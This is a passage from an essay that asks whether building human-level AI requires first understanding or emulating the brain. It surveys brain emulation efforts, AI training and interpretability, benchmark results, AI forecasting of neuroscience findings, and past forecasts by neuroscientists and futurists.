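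The field also lacks agreed tests of success. Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models on ten features, from connectivity to behaviour, and found none that did well on all of them. The zebrafish recordings come with one of the first standard benchmarks, which tests how well a model predicts the fish's future brain activity from its past activity. A model could pass this test for the wrong reasons, as the program that learned to predict the virtual zebrafish did, but that is harder to do when a test involves disturbing the brain.

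Even the definition of "whole brain" is unsettled. The report sets the threshold at 90% of an animal's neurons, but its web version sets it at 95%. Shiu's fly model includes about 91%, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. The threshold is a convention that people could easily agree on. Deciding how closely a copy's behaviour has to match the original's is harder, because that depends on which differences matter to the animal or person.

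## What AI systems built without a theory of the brain show

Building a machine with a mind's abilities might require almost none of the extensive biological knowledge needed to copy a brain. According to premise 3, nobody will build such a machine without understanding thought. AI companies have been testing that prediction for more than a decade, mostly without meaning to.

### Birds and planes

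In his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard it is to build powerful AI, because a complicated brain is about equally likely whether AI is easy or hard to build. Even if powerful AI took only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, he reasons, human brains would still look as complicated as they do now. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy and make birth much harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give children more chances to die before they reproduced. Evolution would therefore favour small brains full of instincts and specialised circuits, even if a big, simple one could do the same work.

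Kokotajlo's example is flight. In the late 1800s a sceptic could have listed many things nobody understood about birds, such as how they soar for long distances without flapping and steer without crashing. Even now there is no comprehensive theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo thought that these mysteries mattered less than an engine's power relative to its weight. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines of the period and found that the ratio had risen steadily. The Wright brothers flew at about the time the ratio matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had chosen the ratio before he saw the data, which makes the match more impressive.

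So by Kokotajlo's standard, a sceptic who names something brains have and machines lack must also show that a machine needs it, and that engineers will not find it soon after their machines are big enough. Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post written partly in answer to Kokotajlo's later forecasts, argues that brains have an advantage in complexity, plasticity and social learning. Listing these advantages does not by itself meet that standard.

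The analogy is a single case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. Engine power was also not enough on its own. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and not much heavier, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo answers that insight decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. That may be right, but we can't test whether someone else would have succeeded in the same decade without the Wrights.

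The Wright brothers understood a good deal about flight. The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* notes that they studied birds, worked on simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They therefore had some theory of wings, even without a theory of birds. The equivalent in AI would be a theory of intelligence that holds for both brains and computers, but Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) describes what researchers have instead as "a muddle of details". The example of flight counts against the claim that builders must understand the biological original, but it does not show that they can succeed without understanding anything.

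### Building by training

The makers of a neural network can do without such a theory because they do not write the rules it follows. They specify three things: an architecture, meaning how the units connect; an objective, which scores the network's output; and data. Training sets the weights of those connections. In the simplest version, each step changes every weight w by

w(new) = w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

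where η is a small number that controls the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight, multiplies its input by that weight, and should turn 2 into 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. One more step gives 2.92 and 5.84. The weight is closing in on 3, though nobody told the program to multiply by three.

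Anyone can read the rule from a single weight. Large language models contain billions and sometimes trillions of them, as Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) note in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, and training adjusts them to predict the next word or piece of a word. The error for each prediction is

error = −log(probability the model gave to the word that came next)

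A model that gives the right word a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69, and one that gives it 1% has an error of 4.6. To reduce this error across a large part of the internet, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, because these all help predict text. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

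*The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (Cannon, 2011) compares copying a brain to riding a bicycle, which people do without knowing the physics. The comparison fits training an AI system better, because a cyclist's brain adjusts after each wobble until the bicycle stays up, and afterwards the cyclist usually can't explain how. Engineers know a great deal about training, including which architectures learn quickly and which data help, but they learned most of it by trial and error, and it isn't a theory of thought.

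### What AI took from neuroscience

Engineers did borrow from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a line at a particular angle in a particular place, and others that respond to such a line anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima modeled an artificial neural network on these cells in 1980. At the end of that decade Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar one, called a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits.

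A convolutional network detects the same small features everywhere in an image. Connecting each of 40,000 pixels to each of 40,000 units takes 1.6 billion weights, whereas a 5-by-5-pixel filter that slides across the image has 25. Engineers could build the network from the general idea of local feature detectors, repeated across the image and then pooled, without needing to know how many types of cell the cortex contains or which chemicals its neurons release.

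The debt partly runs the other way in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who drew on psychologists' studies of animal learning, developed methods that learn from the error in a prediction of reward:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward expected from a situation, and γ discounts rewards that come later. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth 1, and γ is 1. The unexpected light gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives as expected, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it fails to arrive, δ = −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired at the light, did not react to the expected juice and fell quiet when it failed to come. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings using the equation, which engineers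 had already developed.

Replay has a similar history. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that were active together while it explored tended to be active together again while it slept. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games by storing its experiences and training on random samples of them, and its makers cited the hippocampus. But Long-Ji Lin had described the technique for machines in 1992.

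The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, owes even less to neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation, and its main attraction was that it trained quickly on parallel hardware. Neuroscience has given AI some very good hints, but most of them fit in a sentence or two, and Premise 3 requires much more than that.

### What the machines can do

Three results from November 2026 give an idea of current abilities:

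- **Office and technical work.** The analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. They also called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most, so the tasks are not a fair sample of human work.
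- **General tests.** Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The index combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists. A score of 65 does not mean 65% of human ability.
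- **Physical work.** PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is one narrow job, with a failure about once in 25 attempts.

The same systems still make things up. One of the nine tests scores factual recall from −100 to +100, with false answers lowering the score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on this test that month with a score of only 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

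All of these tests measure how well a system performs tasks. Researchers test separately how much a system resembles a brain, by comparing models with recordings of people's brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the human language network, the brain regions that specialise in language. Apart from noise, the strongest language models account for nearly all the variation in how those regions respond to sentences.

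A language model's internal activity may predict the brain's partly because both follow the rate at which words arrive or the position in a story, rather than because the model has reproduced part of the mind. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) cites work by Hadidi and colleagues showing that such signals can strongly affect the results, as can shuffling the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Shuffling puts neighbouring moments of one recording into both sets, which makes prediction too easy.

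A language model can also become more capable while becoming less like the brain. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports that larger models predict text better, but their surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the model's predictions, matches brain scans less well. Engineers who want a more capable model have no reason to stop at the size that best matches the scans.

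Premise 3 has therefore failed for many abilities, including holding a conversation, writing software and answering difficult exam questions. Allen and Greaves's 2011 article treated understanding cognition as a requirement for building the software they had in mind. Without that understanding, developers have since built much of the software that looked out of reach in 2011. Nobody has yet built a machine with the full range of human abilities, so a defender of the premise can make the narrower claim that the remaining abilities require a theory of thought. To make that claim convincing, the defender has to say which abilities those are and why training will not produce them.

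### What brains still do better

The best candidate is learning from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion word pieces, over 100,000 times the number of words the child hears. Kokotajlo sketched an argument, which he thought was good, that human-like efficiency could be decades away. He reasoned that the most important jobs, such as managing a company or leading an army, offer few examples to learn from. Bigger networks learn from less data, but in his argument the trend suggests they would still need more than people do, and evolution's search for a better method was too long for engineers to repeat.

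He did not accept the conclusion, because he had not checked the claims and some seemed false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency. Language models can now pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, without changes to their weights. But this works best when the task resembles something in the training data, and the argument about rare, long jobs is still serious.

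Brains also keep learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, with a knowledge cutoff of June and room for a million word pieces of working text. The model can use new information within that text but loses it in the next conversation unless other software stores it. This limitation resembles H.M.'s inability to form lasting memories. Simply continuing to train a network on new material tends to erase some of what it learned earlier. Outside notes and periodic retraining partly get around these problems, but they are clumsy compared with the way a brain consolidates memories during sleep.

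A brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. David Patterson and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, used 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much. Using this much energy makes machines expensive, but it is a poor reason to think them impossible, because a company trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies.

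Some prominent AI researchers think language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however big they get. LeCun, who has argued this for years, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. On this view, the child's advantage comes from the kind of data, because text leaves out most of what people know about how objects move and what actions lead to. LeCun wants machines that learn to predict the physical world and use those predictions to plan. He may be right, but these machines would also be trained networks, so their success would count against premise 3 just as much as a language model's would.

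Zador, who emphasizes evolved wiring, takes a view closer to premise 3. In 2023 he and many colleagues called for AI research to draw on neuroscience again, with the goal of building machines that handle the physical world as well as animals do. Byrnes's division of the brain also implies that a brain-like machine needs the cortex's learning algorithm and some innate drives. Both views give reason to expect that findings about the brain would help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a small example, in which researchers nudged language models' internal activity along directions that also appear in brain scans of people doing tasks. Across ten models, reasoning accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. But engineers have other ways to raise accuracy by as much, so the result doesn't show that findings about the brain are necessary.

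### Explaining a network whose every unit is readable

Researchers can read every unit and weight in an artificial network, switch off any of them, and rerun the network as often as they like. Artificial networks therefore show how much perfect data helps people explain a system they don't yet understand. They are a harder test than the microprocessor because no designer knows how they work.

With small networks, researchers can succeed completely or nearly so. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained one they had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network had turned the numbers into angles and was combining them with rules such as

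cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

A neural network learned to add by using trigonometric waves, though nobody had given it any trigonometry. Researchers confirmed this explanation by removing the parts of the network's activity that carried the waves, after which it could no longer add. In Marr's terms, they had found the algorithm. Jonas and Kording, using the standard methods of neuroscience, could not do the same for the adders in their chip.

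Large language models are much harder to reverse-engineer, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a second network to separate the activity of one of their models, Claude 3 Sonnet, into as many as 34 million "features", many of which had a recognisable meaning. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activity, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects. In 2025 they traced how a smaller model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activated features for Texas and then for Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. They said their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it covered only part of what the model was doing.

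This is good evidence against premise 3, since Anthropic had built and sold these models before anybody could explain them. It is more discouraging for anyone who wants to understand how the brain computes, because even with complete data and unlimited experiments, researchers have so far explained only a few steps in a network that has no glia or neuropeptides. Still, few people have worked on the problem, mostly for less than ten years, so it is too early to call the work slow.

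### Can AI predict what neuroscientists will find?

AI might also bring the understanding sooner, which would weaken premise 4. A 2024 study by Luo and colleagues drew the most attention to this possibility. Experts rewrote 200 summaries of studies from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, changing the result of each, for instance from an increase to a decrease. Test-takers then saw both versions and had to pick the real one. The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time and the 15 language models 81.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Human accuracy rose only to 66.2% when restricted to the answers with the most self-reported expertise.

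The models did not answer in words. For each version, Luo and colleagues calculated the model's perplexity, which measures how surprising it finds a text of t pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × sum of log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece. If every piece has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered result, so they were also using the background and methods.

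Later work made it less likely that the models understood neuroscience better than neuroscientists did. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained GPT-2 models, small and old-fashioned even then, on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. These models scored at least as well as models trained on normal text, and the larger ones beat the human experts. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and still found similar scores whether the training text ran forward or backward. A program can apparently do well on this test by learning which words tend to occur together in the literature, which is useful for guessing results but does not explain how a brain works.

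Models have also done much worse on harder tests. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and many of the questions were not multiple choice. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which of their predictions were reliable, which a laboratory needs to know before it skips an experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought nobody could predict without the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% throughout.

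Newer models have improved on chance without coming close to replacing the experiment. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents up to eight hours, a web connection and a graphics processor to rank the outcomes of laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. They scored rankings by Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

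A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. With four candidates, a ranking that swaps first with second and third with fourth scores 0.6, and one that moves the third candidate to first place scores 0.4. The best agent averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. Some of those tasks are ones that GPT-6 Astra had found informatively difficult in a pilot, so the score may understate what agents can do on ordinary experiments. Twelve of the thirteen agents also beat chance on 16 tasks from unpublished work, which they could not have looked up.

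The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest effort as at medium effort, with no detectable gain. Tu and colleagues blame poor scientific judgement, because the agents often ran elaborate calculations of quantities that did not determine the outcome. Although none of this is neuroscience, there is no obvious reason why brains would be easier to predict than batteries.

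### Does AI speed up neuroscience?

AI can also help neuroscientists in ways other than predicting results. When The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, surveyed neuroscientists for *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), AI and deep learning featured prominently among the most transformative tools of the past five years. The clearest example is probably PATHFINDER, which cut proofreading 80-fold. Another is the language model that searched for the virtual zebrafish's circuit.

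AI agents can now also take over parts of a study. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly reads papers and analyses data, and reports seven discoveries, some of them in neuroscience. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in the system's reports accurate. Scientists who worked with the system estimated that one run did as much research as they would do in six months, though this was not measured.

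*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test. It used experiments in which researchers switch on particular neurons in flies with light and film what the flies do. Turning the videos into a finding takes seven stages of software, some of which can take a specialist months to write. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably solved several stages on their own, and a few of their solutions matched or beat the scientists'. No agent passed the first stage, which was tracking the bodies of several flies at once. When agents had to do the whole analysis, none got the final result right in 12 attempts, and they found almost none of the real effects on the flies' walking.

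The agents improved steadily when they had labelled examples and a score to raise. They did badly when they had to judge their own work, and sometimes carried on after looking at a picture that clearly showed an error. Stronger models have come out since, so these particular failures may already be out of date. The pattern still matters for premise 4, whose best support is the shortage of theory. AI has made tracing neurons far cheaper, but that task has a right answer that people can check. Nobody has defined a score that measures whether an agent is getting closer to a theory of planning.

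Experiments also take time that no software can remove. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The semaglutide trials took about 58 months, including about 24 of treatment for each participant. Even if AI had made everything else instantaneous, the trials would have been only 2.4 times faster. AI could save more time by choosing better drugs to test, since each avoided failure would save about five years. That requires more reliable predictions than those used to justify testing semaglutide. Basic neuroscience has more room to speed up. If a mouse experiment takes 4 weeks of recording and 12 of planning and analysis, eliminating the 12 weeks would make it four times faster, and a laboratory could also run several experiments at once.

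## What neuroscientists forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Premise 4 is a forecast that the understanding will not come within decades, and neuroscientists seem the natural people to ask about it. Most of the dates they have given are for copying a brain, probably because a finished copy is easier to define than a finished explanation.

### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. One group, the "engram experts", had published on the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

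| Group | Working email addresses | Replies | Response rate | Finished the survey | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

Because so few people replied, the respondents may not be typical. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation had no special reason to answer. A bigger worry is that respondents answered questions about memories in preserved brains before the questions about dates, and this order may have made emulation seem more plausible. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them.

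The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's "internal causal structure" so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. They then asked "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
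|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The range from 2075 to 2200 describes how unsure a typical respondent was about the date for humans, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

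A typical respondent therefore gives a human emulation about a 10% chance of arriving in the next fifty years. Only 10.3% of respondents give it less than a 10% chance of ever arriving.

The dates do not follow the number of neurons. A mouse has about 230,000 times as many as a worm, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. For each step,

years per doubling = years between the two dates ÷ log₂(ratio of neuron numbers)

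This gives 20 ÷ 17.8, or 1.1 years, from worm to mouse and 60 ÷ 10.3, or 5.8 years, from mouse to human. At the worm-to-mouse rate, the human emulation would arrive around 2077. There is good reason to expect the last step to be slow, since researchers cannot engineer a person's neurons to glow, but we can't tell from the survey whether respondents had this in mind.

Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. At least half of those who answered were 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Yet the median estimate was only 62% for the chance that an emulation could, even in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memories from a complete map of its brain and recordings of its cells. Someone who sees a 38% chance that this is impossible should not be 90% confident that it will happen. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of other kinds of data, or gave dates on the assumption that emulation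 is possible. If everyone made that assumption, the 50% date for a human would move from 2125 to about 2180, because an overall chance of 50% requires an 81% chance (0.5 ÷ 0.62) if emulation is possible.

Respondents disagreed more about memory itself. The researchers asked how likely it was that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median.

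Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that expertise made no significant difference to these answers. The engram experts' median was 30% and the COSYNE group's was 50%, but with so few experts the researchers could not rule out chance (p = 0.10). The groups also answered at different times, as the experts' survey closed on 20 September and most COSYNE members were invited on 3 October, the day after Nature published the FlyWire map and Shiu's working model of the fly brain. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation and modelling had no significant correlation with the answers either. These comparisons only covered decoding memories, so experts might still give different dates for an emulation.

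### Adolphs's list of unsolved problems

Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, avoided exact dates. Inspired by David Hilbert's famous list of 23 problems in mathematics, Adolphs (2015), in *The unsolved problems of neuroscience*, listed 23 questions and sorted 20 of them by when somebody might answer them. Neuroskeptic, in *What are the Unsolved Problems of Neuroscience?*, reproduced the list, which looks like this when arranged by subject:

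| When | How the brain works | Maps and recordings | Disease and improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, or soon will be | Single neurons; how the senses pick up signals | Worm connectome; imaging 100,000 live neurons | |
| Within 50 years | Circuits; learning and memory; sleep and dreams; decisions; abstract ideas | Mouse connectome; imaging a live mouse brain | Causes of psychiatric and neurological illness |
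| Solvable, but "who knows when" | How the mouse brain computes | Human connectome; imaging a live human brain | Cures; making everybody's brain work at its best |
| Perhaps never | How the human brain computes; flexible thought; conscious experience | | |

Adolphs thus expected scientists to learn what causes brain diseases by about 2065, but thought they might never learn how the human brain computes. If he is right about the order, there is a stronger way to make the objection's argument from Alzheimer's to thought. People who have not explained the disease have probably not understood thought either, because explaining the disease is easier. This holds even if explaining the disease is not part of understanding thought.

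That inference supports premise 2, which hardly anyone disputes, but gives little support to premise 4. People do not always solve easier problems first, especially when different people work on them by different methods. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood in a circuit, nearly three centuries before doctors connected heart attacks with blocked arteries in living patients. Adolphs's order also means that explaining Alzheimer's would be a poor sign that we were close to explaining thought.

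He put cures after causes because he thought people need to understand psychiatric illnesses before they can cure them. But treatments have often come before that understanding. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania, and psychiatrists still cannot fully explain why it works.

Neuroskeptic objected to the idea of a "complete connectome" of the mouse or human because every brain is wired differently and its wiring keeps changing. He wanted researchers to look for the processes that form and change connections. That is good advice for understanding brains in general, but someone copying a particular brain would still want a map of that brain.

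Some of Adolphs's classifications already look wrong. He counted imaging 100,000 neurons at millisecond resolution as solved or nearly solved. Eleven years later, researchers can film most of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, but only about once a second, a thousand times too slow. He may have been too cautious about the mouse connectome, given how fast the cost of mapping is falling. His "perhaps never" is harder to test, because one of the three questions he gave no date for is what would count as an explanation of how the brain works.

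### What the builders expect

People who work on emulation give much earlier dates. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could take three to eight years, and that a human emulation was a few decades away. These estimates accompany the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so they are not independent of it.

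Three to eight years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2034. The typical respondent to the 2024 survey did not expect even a worm model before 2045, and a fly has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of success. The survey required behaviour indistinguishable from the original animal's, whereas the report's 90% threshold concerns only the number of neurons, so a fly model could meet that threshold on time and still fail the survey's test.

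The builders also had more recent information. The survey closed seven months before Google released PATHFINDER, its neuron-tracing software, and researchers who trace neurons learn of such advances sooner than sleep researchers do.

Selection probably matters more than either, because neuroscientists who think emulation is hopeless rarely spend their careers on it. Builders will therefore give earlier dates than the rest of the field even if everyone is honest. Schons is a partial exception because he once thought the idea absurd. Builders also need funders to believe the goal is within reach. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a guide to new technologies for policymakers, warns that popular interest in neuroscience far exceeds scientific understanding and leads to overhyped claims of imminent revolutions. These are reasons to discount the builders' dates, but a critic still has to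 show what is wrong with their cost and data estimates.

None of these dates is for understanding cognition, which could come before or after emulation. It could come first because understanding may not require data on every neuron, while emulation would. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026) compares a brain region to a choir of a thousand voices, in which listening to 1% of the singers gives a good idea of the music.

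Understanding could also come long after emulation, or never. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, one of the leaders in mapping brains, answered "No" when asked whether anyone would ever have a holistic understanding of the brain. A contributor to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's collection compared the brain to human culture, which scholars have studied for much longer without coming close to fully understanding it. Both may be right about complete understanding, but reverse-engineering the mind could require less.

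The Allen Institute suggests that a digital brain could help scientists understand Alzheimer's by letting them run many virtual experiments. The copy would then come before the explanation of the disease, which is the reverse of the order the objection assumes. However, a model made only of neurons and synapses contains no amyloid, immune cells or blood vessels. Researchers could use it to study how lost synapses lead to lost memories, but to study why the synapses disappear, they would have to add much of the biology that people working on brain emulation hope to leave out.

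### Is the field coming apart?

Allen and Greaves expected neuroscience to slow down partly because each advance would require more specialised knowledge. The Transmitter's survey gives that view some support. About half of the neuroscientists who responded in 2025 said the field was becoming more fragmented, and they blamed the volume of research, specialised training and competition between laboratories. About a quarter said it was becoming much more interconnected.

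Several respondents thought the field had never been unified. In The Transmitter's *Is neuroscience a coherent field?*, Jimmy Dooley of Purdue University said that human and animal research, and cellular and systems research, have never been one field. If so, fragmentation cannot explain a recent slowdown. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra made the more worrying complaint that attempts at unifying theories are becoming narrower.

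The respondents also disagreed about what the field should prioritise over the next ten years. Some named basic problems such as intelligence and natural behaviour, and just as many wanted a shift towards treatments. According to The Transmitter, the US National Institutes of Health raised its spending on neuroscience-related projects from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, but those projects range from spinal injuries to sleep, so not all of that money goes to studying how people think. The site also reports that many researchers now expect American funding cuts to shrink the workforce, so a forecast based on the past fifteen years of spending may be too optimistic.

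### Markram's promise

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made a famous forecast that failed. He told a TED audience in 2009 that if his Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years (Mineault, 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*). By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

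Meanwhile, Markram had persuaded the European Commission to back the Human Brain Project, a ten-year effort with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Markram (2013) argued that neuroscience had yet to make a real contribution to computing, and that brain research could in principle lead to machines that recognise and grasp a toy as a child does. A year earlier, however, a convolutional network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and its makers had built it without simulating a brain.

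In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission protesting against the Human Brain Project. An article on the dispute, Deccan Herald's *Brain science troubles*, makes much the same complaint as Horgan, that Alzheimer's and schizophrenia are still hard to treat after decades of research. Markram was removed as the project's leader in 2015, and the project turned partly to building databases and software for other researchers. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human mind.

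Mineault blames Markram's overpromising, friction between more than a hundred institutions, and a plan that relied on simulating details without measuring them. The last seems the most important, because a larger computer cannot make up for not knowing how strong the synapses are. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had warned in 2014 that simulating every subcellular detail was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations". The journal eLife later assessed a paper from the collaboration and called its results solid, but said the researchers could probably have got them from a much smaller part of the model.

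Markram's failure is a reason to give less weight to confident ten-year forecasts from people seeking money for the work. It is poor evidence that nobody can copy a brain, because he tried before anyone had mapped even a fly's wiring.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. Graphics cards at about that price performed roughly 100 trillion low-precision operations a second in 2019. His forecast was too high by a factor of about 200, even though computing power was the part of his case that rested most directly on smooth growth trends.

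In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that reverse-engineering the brain would be an important source for them. In 2010 he predicted that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. If these are versions of the same forecast, the date slipped by five years between 2005 and 2010. His forecast of the result turned out much better than his account of how people would reach it. The mid-2020s did bring software with many human abilities, but the companies that made it had not reverse-engineered the brain first.

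Kurzweil's best-known forecast, for 2029, has not yet been settled. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by the end of 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Under the bet's terms, each of three judges must interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, people who chatted with it and a human for five minutes picked it as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute test is much easier than a two-hour one, but few people who mocked the 2029 date in 2010 expected a machine to get even that far so soon. If Kurzweil wins, it will count against premise 3, because the winning machine will almost certainly come from training.

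### The bet on consciousness

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Such a signature would be brain activity that reliably goes with conscious experience. The bet did not require explaining why brain activity feels like anything, which Chalmers calls the hard problem. In June 2023 the two agreed that nobody had found a clear signature, and Koch handed over the wine.

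By then researchers had organised a test of two leading theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts influence one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this broadcast. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. The Cogitate Consortium then showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity by three methods. It published the results in Nature in 2025.

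Neither theory did well. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did, but it also predicted that regions there would stay synchronised, and they did not. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but not every detail, and it mostly lacked the second burst of activity that workspace theorists expected when a picture disappeared. Supporters of both theories offered explanations for the failed predictions and kept their theories. Experts also disagreed about which theories were scientific. In 2023, 25 years after the bet and after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

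Adolphs put conscious experience among the questions people may never answer, so Koch had bet on a very hard problem. His loss is weaker evidence about when neuroscientists might explain planning or memory. Someone could also build a machine that plans without settling what consciousness is. Koch made a new bet with Chalmers for 2048.

### A 2014 book, reviewed in 2026

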